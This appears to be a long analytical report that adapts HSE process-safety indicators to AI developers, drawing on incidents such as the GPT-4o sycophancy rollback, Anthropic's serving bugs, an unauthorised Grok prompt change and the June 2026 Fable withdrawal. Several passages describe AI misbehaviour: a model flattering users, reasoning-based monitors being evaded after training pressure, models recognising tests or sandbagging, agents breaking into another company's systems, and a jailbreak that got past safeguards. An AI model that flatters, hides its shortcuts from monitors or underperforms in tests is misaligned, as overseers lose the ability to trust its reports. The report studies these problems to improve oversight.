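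### GPT-4o: an update that passed its checks

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a retrained GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had run automated tests and safety checks, asked experts to spend time with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch the model.

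Both leading indicators would have been at 100%, because OpenAI assessed the update and then approved it. The first might have been lower because it requires an "adequate" assessment, but only if a reviewer had already suspected what was missing. The version based on completed actions would have been more likely to reveal the problem. If OpenAI had logged an action to resolve the experts' unease before release, that action would still have been open on 24 April.

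The trial on users was a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same kind of rating, so the trial partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to win. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

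The fault surfaced once the update was in use. OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday.

The lagging indicator would have risen by one while the leading ones stayed perfect. HSE interprets that combination as staff doing the wrong thing, and OpenAI came to much the same conclusion. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with behaviour and personality could block a launch. The indicators would therefore have diagnosed the problem correctly but would not have warned of it in advance.

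### Anthropic: three faults in the serving software

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load, on 29 August, raised the share to 16% at the worst point.
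- From 25 August, a misconfigured server sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The system could then discard the most likely word.

Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 for a problem related to the compiler fault. Engineers removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. A fitter on a chemical site can make the same mistake when removing a temporary clamp from a pipe.

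Anthropic's report does not give the approval history of these changes. If Anthropic had counted only new models as updates, none of these changes would have affected either leading indicator. If it had counted every change, the indicators might still have been at 100%, since a load-balancing change can be assessed and approved as routine. Anyone approving the 29 August change would have needed to know about the routing fault from 5 August to see the danger.

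Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. Anthropic's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

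A post-change check could easily have missed the first fault in its early form. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 fresh test questions through the live service and normally gets 900 right, give or take about 9. Misrouting 0.8% of them affects 8 questions. Even if half of those answers are spoiled, the score falls by only 4, well within ordinary variation. At 16%, the fault would spoil 80 answers and be obvious, provided the test questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one critic, the programmer Mike Hearn, who found the apparent absence of unit tests (checks on small pieces of code) the most interesting part of the affair.

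Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, in 2026, that made Claude Code, its coding assistant, worse. One, released on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

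Another was a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those showed a 3% drop. Drops that small are hard to detect. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, a developer would need about 2,300 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% false alarm rate. It could use fewer tasks if it gave both versions the same ones.

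The remaining change was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, accepting slightly lower intelligence for much faster answers. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the decision after 34 days. Whether the change belongs in the lagging count depends on who sets the "desired standard", because the service met Anthropic's standard but not its customers'. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

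Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. HSE left out many of these post-change checks for brevity, but a developer should include them. The developer should also report the smallest decline in quality that each check could detect, because a 100% completion rate would have been little help against faults that the tests could not detect.

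### xAI: a change outside the review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one in which a user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual code review.

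HSE's authorisation indicator seems well suited to this case, but its result depends on the data used to calculate it. If xAI had made 40 prompt changes that month and calculated the percentage from its review records, the unauthorised change would have had no record, and the result would have been 39 out of 39, or 100%. Comparing the prompt in use with the last approved version would have shown 39 approvals for 40 changes, or 97.5%. Software can make that comparison every few minutes and raise an alarm at the first difference. A monthly report would have been far too slow, since Grok's strange answers appeared in public posts and stopped within a few hours.

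An earlier warning came in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. The lagging indicator would therefore have stood at one by February, three months before the May incident, and the same weakness was apparently behind both. This is the best evidence in the three cases for HSE's method, because a proper investigation in February might have led to a repair that prevented the May incident.

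After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised further checks. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also planned a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Outsiders can comment on changes to the published prompts, but they cannot tell from them which prompt is running.

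Even an authorised change can go wrong, because reviewers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from reading its prompt. In July, xAI removed another directive from Grok's prompt during an outcry over Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A reviewer's approval of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave as intended, unless someone has also tested the model with that prompt.

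### OpenAI's releases in 2026

HSE advises sites to review the full set of indicators "every few years". OpenAI's 2026 releases show how much a developer can change in less than a year.

| 2026 | Models | Changes to access and safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | GPT-5.5 | |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Three access levels for security work |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Stricter cyber safeguards |
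| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Stronger refusals and stricter rules for flagged accounts |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber | Approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber |

The list leaves out any prompt or serving changes that OpenAI did not announce, but it still contains four general-purpose models in about seven months, or roughly one every two months. At that pace, a site that reviewed its indicators every three years would go through about 18 models between reviews.

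HSE advises that a new process or a change to the plant can be a reason to change the indicators. A developer could reasonably treat every major model as both a new process and a plant change, and review its indicators at each release instead of on a fixed date. This would keep the indicators from going stale, but it would leave the developer with only two months of data on each model.

### Ten failures to notice a doubling

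Suppose the old version averaged *m* observed failures every two months, and the update doubles that to 2*m*. The developer wants a threshold that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and catches a doubling about 80% of the time.

If failures occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the average. The threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above √*m* to keep false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 below √(2*m*) to catch a doubling 80% of the time. The two averages therefore have to be far enough apart:

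√(2*m*) − √*m* ≥ (1.645 + 0.84)/2 ≈ 1.24

The left side equals 0.414√*m*, so √*m* must be at least 3 and *m* at least 9. An exact calculation gives almost the same answer. The chance of catching a doubling is 79% with nine expected failures and 84% with ten, so ten per period is a sensible minimum.

A developer that observes 20 failures a year would expect only about three in the life of a two-month version.

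| Expected failures if nothing has changed | Failures needed to raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 (two months) | 8 | 2% | 35% |
| 10 (six months) | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 20 (one year) | 29 | 3% | 97% |

With two months of data, the developer would miss a doubled failure rate about two times in three. Lowering the threshold to seven would catch half of the doublings, with a false alarm rate just above 5%. Waiting six months would give enough data, but the developer would have replaced the model twice by then.

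These figures are also optimistic because they treat the old failure rate as known. A developer that has only the previous version's count for comparison needs about 18 expected failures instead of ten. It must also allow for growth, since a version with twice as many users may have twice as many failures without being any worse. The count can still catch large changes. Even at 3.3 expected failures, the threshold of eight would detect a fivefold increase about 99% of the time.

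Testing is a better way to find moderate changes. If a safeguard fails on 1% of test prompts, running 1,000 of them should produce about ten failures, and the developer can do this before release. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra when it retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But an update can change how dangerous a failure is or what the test measures, and either change makes a comparison between versions unfair.

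### A more dangerous model behind the same controls

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three successive OpenAI models. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. AISI had not planted a way in. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

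GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, which Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports. A real company might be harder to break into, because the test network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Those conditions do not explain the gap between the models.

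The storage site has an equivalent when it empties and cleans a tank to switch products, for example from lubricating oil to gasoline. A tank that leaked oil twice last year and gasoline once this year has a better lagging result but a greater risk of fire.

OpenAI's safeguards improved as its models became more capable. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Without filters, Sol would answer 410 of every 1,000 such requests and Astra would answer 85. The lagging indicator would fall by 79%, but the risk would fall only if Astra's answers were, on average, less than 4.8 times as dangerous as Sol's.

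The available test results conflict on whether it was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges and Astra solved 86. If danger grew in the same proportion, about 2.5 times, the risk would have fallen by nearly half. But on a hardened network, successes rose from none to 11, which can't be expressed as a multiple. The risk of simpler attacks may well have fallen with Astra while a risk of harder ones appeared for the first time.

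A proper assessment before release can find such a change, as OpenAI's did. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the then-unreleased Astra. A model can receive that rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". The first leading indicator would have been 100% both times, because both assessments were done. Managers needed to know what the assessments found, so a report should give the hazard rating beside the failure count and start a new count when the rating changes.

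### An update that changes the measurement

Some developers look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

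Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others, and the model takes 1,000 shortcuts both before and after the training. The monitor's count would fall from 888 to 636. Managers would see a 28% improvement, although the model would be behaving no better and the monitor would be missing more than three times as many shortcuts.

The case is more troubling than a broken gauge, because the same change improved the figure and weakened the monitor. The penalty made the model openly discuss shortcuts less often, which is also what a developer would hope to see after a successful correction. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An indicator therefore needs at least one measure of shortcuts that does not depend on the reasoning, such as tasks where the finished work shows whether the model took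 one. If the two measures diverge after an update, the developer should check whether the monitor has become less reliable before concluding that the model has improved.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can sometimes recognise a test and respond differently, whereas a level alarm responds the same way whether a technician or a faulty pump has raised the liquid. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a subsection on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

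A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on a comparison between versions. Suppose both versions refuse 99% of harmful requests when they recognise a test and 90% otherwise. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 80%, the measured refusal rate rises from 91.8% to 97.2%.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused in tests | 91.8% | 97.2% |
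| Harmful requests refused in ordinary use | 90% | 90% |

The failure rate in tests falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, but what users can obtain does not change. More test prompts would only make this misleading estimate more precise. A developer can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, as OpenAI does when it replays old ChatGPT exchanges with a new model. The developer can also estimate how often each version recognises a test and report that figure with the result.

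Deliberate underperformance would have the opposite effect on capability tests, making a model look less dangerous than it is. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence because the model may have held back. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol did so, and it also did worse than Astra on Irregular's challenges. But a developer that relaxed its safeguards because a new model had failed a test would be assuming that the model had tried.

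## Incident response compared with emergency arrangements

When an access check, a usage filter or an update fails, the developer has to contain the damage. It may need to lock an account, repair a filter or withdraw a model from all users. The emergency arrangements at HSE's storage site serve the same purpose. They include shutting off pumps, fighting fires, evacuating the dock and calling the emergency services.

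### Why HSE counts parts instead of disasters

The desired outcome of emergency arrangements is that a major incident does as little harm as possible. HSE's reasons for not counting failures to achieve it are that major incidents are very rare on any one site and that, after one, it is hard to tell whether the damage was worse than it should have been. For example, losing two tanks to a fire might be a bad result, or a very good one if a slower crew would have lost ten.

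The site instead counts the elements of its emergency procedure that fail to meet their designed performance standard. An element such as a fire pump or a call to the ship at the jetty can fail during an exercise, so the site can collect data without a fire.

The leading indicators also measure performance. One is the percentage of shutdown and isolation systems that work to standard when tested, and the other is the percentage of staff and contractors who take the correct action in an emergency. HSE rejected the percentage of staff trained and the percentage of exercises completed to schedule because neither measures how well the arrangements work.

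The failure count can mislead if the exercise schedule is left out. As with the tank alarms, testing less often makes the count look better, and a site that cancels all its exercises will report no failures from them. The number of exercises therefore belongs beside the failure count, even though the number of exercises alone is a poor measure of performance.

### The emergency pair and its literal translation

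| | Emergency arrangements | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired safety outcome | A major incident does as little harm as possible | An incident involving the model does as little harm as possible |
| Leading indicator | Percentage of shutdown and isolation systems that work to standard when tested | Percentage of containment functions, such as suspending accounts, that work to standard when tested |
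| Leading indicator | Percentage of staff and contractors who take the correct action in an emergency | Percentage of on-call staff who take the correct action in an exercise or incident |
| Lagging indicator | Number of elements of the emergency procedure that fail to meet their standard | Number of response functions that fail to meet their standard, in an exercise or incident |

A developer can rehearse at least seven response functions without waiting for anything to go wrong.

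| Function | Possible exercise | A fault it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the alarm | Send a mock jailbreak report to the public reporting address on a Saturday night | Nobody with authority to act reads it until Monday |
| Suspending accounts | Suspend a test account in the middle of a long task | The ban blocks new logins but the task carries on |
| Revoking keys, the secret codes that let software use a model | Revoke a test key and try it in every region | Some servers still accept it |
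| Patching a filter | Give engineers a new jailbreak and time the repair | The patch stops the example but not a reworded version |
| Restoring an older model | Move a small share of requests back to it | The current filters do not work with the old model |
| Withdrawing a model | Remove a test model from every product and partner platform | One partner's service keeps answering |
| Telling authorities | Give staff a mock case file and ask for a finished report | Nobody knows who decides whether the case is reportable |

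OpenAI restored an older model in a real incident, after the GPT-4o update. Most developers will rarely need some of these functions, so an exercise may be the only way to find out whether they work.

### A good fit, with one result counted twice

Incident response suits HSE's method better than the other three controls do. An exercise has a known starting time, and an observer can record what happens. Observers will agree on whether a revoked key still works, but might disagree on whether a filter should have blocked a request. The developer already holds the data. The procedure for switching off a model also changes less between versions than the model does.

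Many of the faults develop slowly, too, as staff leave, phone numbers change, and teams launch products without adding them to the shutdown list. Attackers have less influence over incident response than over a filter, although they can strike at a weekend or open a new account after a ban.

However, the two kinds of indicator can record the same events. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests of its containment functions and 2 fail. The leading indicator is 95% and the lagging indicator is 2. If no other failures occur, the lagging count adds no information, and the two indicators can never diverge in the way that HSE uses for diagnosis.

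A developer can restore some independence by taking the leading figure from routine tests of single functions, and the lagging count from real incidents and unannounced exercises run by another team. Good results in routine tests but poor results in exercises would then suggest that the functions work separately but not together. This pattern is quite likely, because if a response needs all seven functions and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

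The number of tests also matters. A function that fails 53% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing four quarterly tests in a row, so a year without failures is weak evidence that it is reliable. A developer can automate some tests, such as suspending an account or revoking a key, and run them daily. After 365 passes in a row, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.8%. Exercises that involve lawyers, managers and outside companies are too expensive to repeat that often.

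### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how quickly a developer could withdraw its best models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards that let them identify several software vulnerabilities and obtain code showing how to exploit one of them.

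After the government learned of Amazon's findings, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The next steps appear in copies of companies' status notices from IsDown (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026; *Netlify incident*, 2026).

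| Time (UTC) | Time since the order | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June, 21:21 | 0 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, 00:50 | 3 hours 29 minutes | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 13 June, 01:26 | 4 hours 5 minutes | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 13 June, 08:25 | 11 hours 4 minutes | Netlify, a web company that passes customers' requests to Claude, announces that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

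These are the times of the notices, so they show only roughly how long the withdrawal took. Anthropic may have cut off its own users before it updated the status page, and Amazon may have finished after its notice. About four hours is a reasonable estimate for the main services. In the earlier example of a public jailbreak that attracts 1,000 harmful requests a day, a four-hour delay would let through about 170. The performance standard determines whether that is acceptable, and the developer needs to set it before the emergency.

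The clearest weakness was that Anthropic could not withdraw the models selectively. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply at once only by suspending all users. By Anthropic's account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Taken literally, the indicator would record a successful withdrawal because both models were switched off. Exercises should therefore include partial withdrawals, such as one country or one capability, and count the legitimate users who lose access unnecessarily.

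Withdrawing one model can also push its users onto another and overload it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had 12 minutes of elevated errors that evening, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). There is no evidence that the withdrawal caused them, and Opus had similar trouble at other times that month. But a drill that switches off a little-used test model would not reveal such an overload.

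The episode tested how fast Anthropic could carry out a decision that the government had made. In most emergencies, the developer must first notice the problem and decide to switch off a product that earns money. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so without the order it would probably have left Fable running.

Restoring access took much longer. The government approved Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The outage of about 18 days included talks with the government, so it does not show how long the repair took.

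Anthropic is now setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has also promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, but the promise sets no deadline for confirmation. An indicator that starts timing at confirmation would show no delay even if a report had waited a week to be assessed.

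### When a developer cannot withdraw a model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because people used it through services that Anthropic and its partners controlled. A developer cannot control downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Suspending accounts, revoking keys, patching filters, restoring an older version and withdrawing the model do not affect those copies. Of the seven functions, only raising the alarm and telling authorities still work. The same is true when someone steals the weights of a closed model.

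A chemical site has a similar problem once gas has crossed the fence, because closing a valve will not bring the gas back. The gas does disperse, though, while people can keep copying a file indefinitely.

Good exercise results could hide this limit. A developer with eight hosted models and two open-weight ones could test withdrawal only on the hosted models and report a 100% success rate. It should also report how many models it cannot withdraw. For those models, the decision to release the weights matters far more than any later response.

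### What the reporting laws require

Telling authorities is the one function for which lawmakers have set the standard. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
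- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

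New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and sets its deadlines in *Section 1422* (2026). The definitions in Illinois SB 315 closely follow both states', according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) describe who receives the reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
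| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Accounts differ |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |

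New York's wording makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a final conclusion, because the reporting period can start once the developer has enough facts. In Illinois, the broadcaster WAND described the 72-hour period as starting when a company learns of an incident, but the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Cities 92.9 that it starts when the incident occurs. Under Didech's version, a developer could miss the deadline before learning of the incident.

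The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets reporting deadlines that vary with the type of incident. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

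The California and New York definitions leave out most near misses, since only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview without permission apparently injured nobody, so their access would not have qualified. The method that Amazon's researchers found for getting past Fable's safeguards would not have qualified either. OpenAI's agents did damage when they broke into Hugging Face, but on the published facts that break-in also seems not to qualify, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI. HSE's lagging indicators are meant to capture events like these.

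The 24-hour rule covers only a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. On a literal reading, an attack that is about to cause its first harm may not yet be a critical safety incident, so the duty might begin only after someone has been hurt.

### What punctual reports can prove

A developer that files every report on time has shown that its staff can meet a deadline once they have recognised a reportable incident. Timely reporting matters because a late report could delay help or leave other companies exposed to the same fault, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the response.

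Suppose five incidents meet the legal definition. One developer notices four, decides that three are reportable, and files all three on time. Its punctuality is 100%, but the authorities learn of only 60% of the incidents. A developer with a more cautious legal team might report all four that it noticed, one of them late. Its punctuality would be 75%, but the authorities would learn of 80% of the incidents.

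A report can also meet its deadline but arrive too late to be useful. If a model contributes to an injury on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 30 April, a report to California on 14 May meets the 15-day deadline, but the state learns of the injury 74 days after it happened. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can investigate jailbreaks. In this example, a developer that deleted its records after 30 days would have deleted the relevant conversation a month before it discovered the model's role in the injury.

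Most developers will probably file no reports, because the definitions are so narrow. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer with no reports had no serious incidents, missed them, or classified them as less serious. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies for lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. New York will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

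Exercises can test how well staff decide whether a case must be reported. A developer could give its on-call staff 20 mock case files, 10 of which meet the legal definition, and record how long they take and which cases they misclassify. It could also ask a second team to recheck real cases that the first team decided not to report. If the second team would have reported 2 of 50 such cases, the developer would have found a fault that its punctuality figure does not measure. Illinois's law is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and an auditor with access to the case files could also recheck these decisions.

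## Harms that go unreported or unseen

A developer's staff can classify an incident only if they hear about it, and any lagging indicator counts a harm only if someone notices it, connects it to the model and records it. The probability that all three happen, called the detection probability, could be very low for some AI harms.

### Five ways to miss a harm

Some harms happen outside the developer's service, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The break-in came to light in July 2026, and by 3 August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) had written to OpenAI about it. That was quick, probably because the victim was a technology company with its own security staff.

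Most victims may not know that AI played any part in what happened to them. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that the suspect asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun minutes before the attack. Nobody at the scene could have known about these alleged exchanges. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that one victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities had disclosed what ChatGPT told the suspect.

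WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that OpenAI learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was the suspect's, and told the police. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime" and had given factual answers that were widely available in public sources. On that view no control failed, so the lagging count would stay the same even though OpenAI knew about the harm.

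Missing logs can make a harm impossible to trace, and such cases are hard to document because the logs would have been the evidence. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to collect logs when a service runs across many separate systems. One company may hold the conversation and another the record of what an agent did next, so neither may be able to reconstruct the whole event.

A developer also has no logs when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse images, and that many organisations do not monitor for this. The people who make the images will not report them. If the police find the images, they may be unable to tell which model produced them, so the developer may never find out.

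Finally, a newspaper or a court may hear of a harm before the authorities do. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In September, Mother Jones magazine published an account of the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. The details shocked the province's attorney general, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not describe its sources, so the details are still allegations.

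| Event | Who found out what | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida State University shooting, 17 April 2025 | OpenAI identified the suspect's account in late April 2025 | Under two weeks |
| | The chat records became public in April 2026 | About a year |
| | Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 10 February 2026 | OpenAI had found a second account of the shooter's by 26 February | At most 16 days |
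| | The attorney general responded to the magazine's account on 24 September | 7 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, discovered in July 2026 | 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August | About a month at most after discovery |

Lawsuits can reveal many harms at once, but late. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of one general-purpose model every two months,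 a harm that surfaces after a year comes from a model about six releases old.

Delays also distort trends. Suppose 40 harms happen in a quarter and all eventually surface, after exponentially distributed delays averaging 12 months. Managers would know of about 5 by the end of the quarter and about 27 a year later. If harms kept happening at the same rate, the latest quarter would always look the safest.

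### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published the survey by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. These add up to 216, though the survey gives the total as over 250. The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding most of the others by following citations and asking workshop participants. They then sorted remarks from the workshops and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring and a list of unsolved problems.

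The survey describes the sharing of information about AI systems as immature. Researchers do not agree on what "AI incident" means. Each public database of incidents uses its own criteria, so two databases can give different totals for the same year without either being wrong. No central body receives reports of serious flaws, and participants were unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security hole.

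Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. Participants mentioned a lack of incentives, and some of the papers cite legal exposure and trade secrets. Even a willing company may have promised its business customers not to share their data. A developer also may not know how people use its model in another company's product unless that company passes the information on.

One participant said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". An example comes from the public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its entry *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026) is dated 3 May 2026, more than a year after the attack, and bases its classification on what a news article stated. A database built this way will include a mass shooting, but it is likely to miss a small harm spread over thousands of people because newspapers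 would not report any one person's case.

This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult, and it does not measure how many incidents they miss. NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the point about news coverage comes from one anonymous remark. The survey does not estimate the detection probability.

### What a count can hide

If *h* harms occur in a year and the developer notices each one with probability *q*, the expected count is

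expected count = *h* × *q*

With 200 harms (*h*) and a detection probability (*q*) of 5%, the developer expects to count 10. The count alone doesn't reveal *h* or *q*, so very different situations can produce the same count.

| Harms | Detection probability | Expected count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 5% | 10 |
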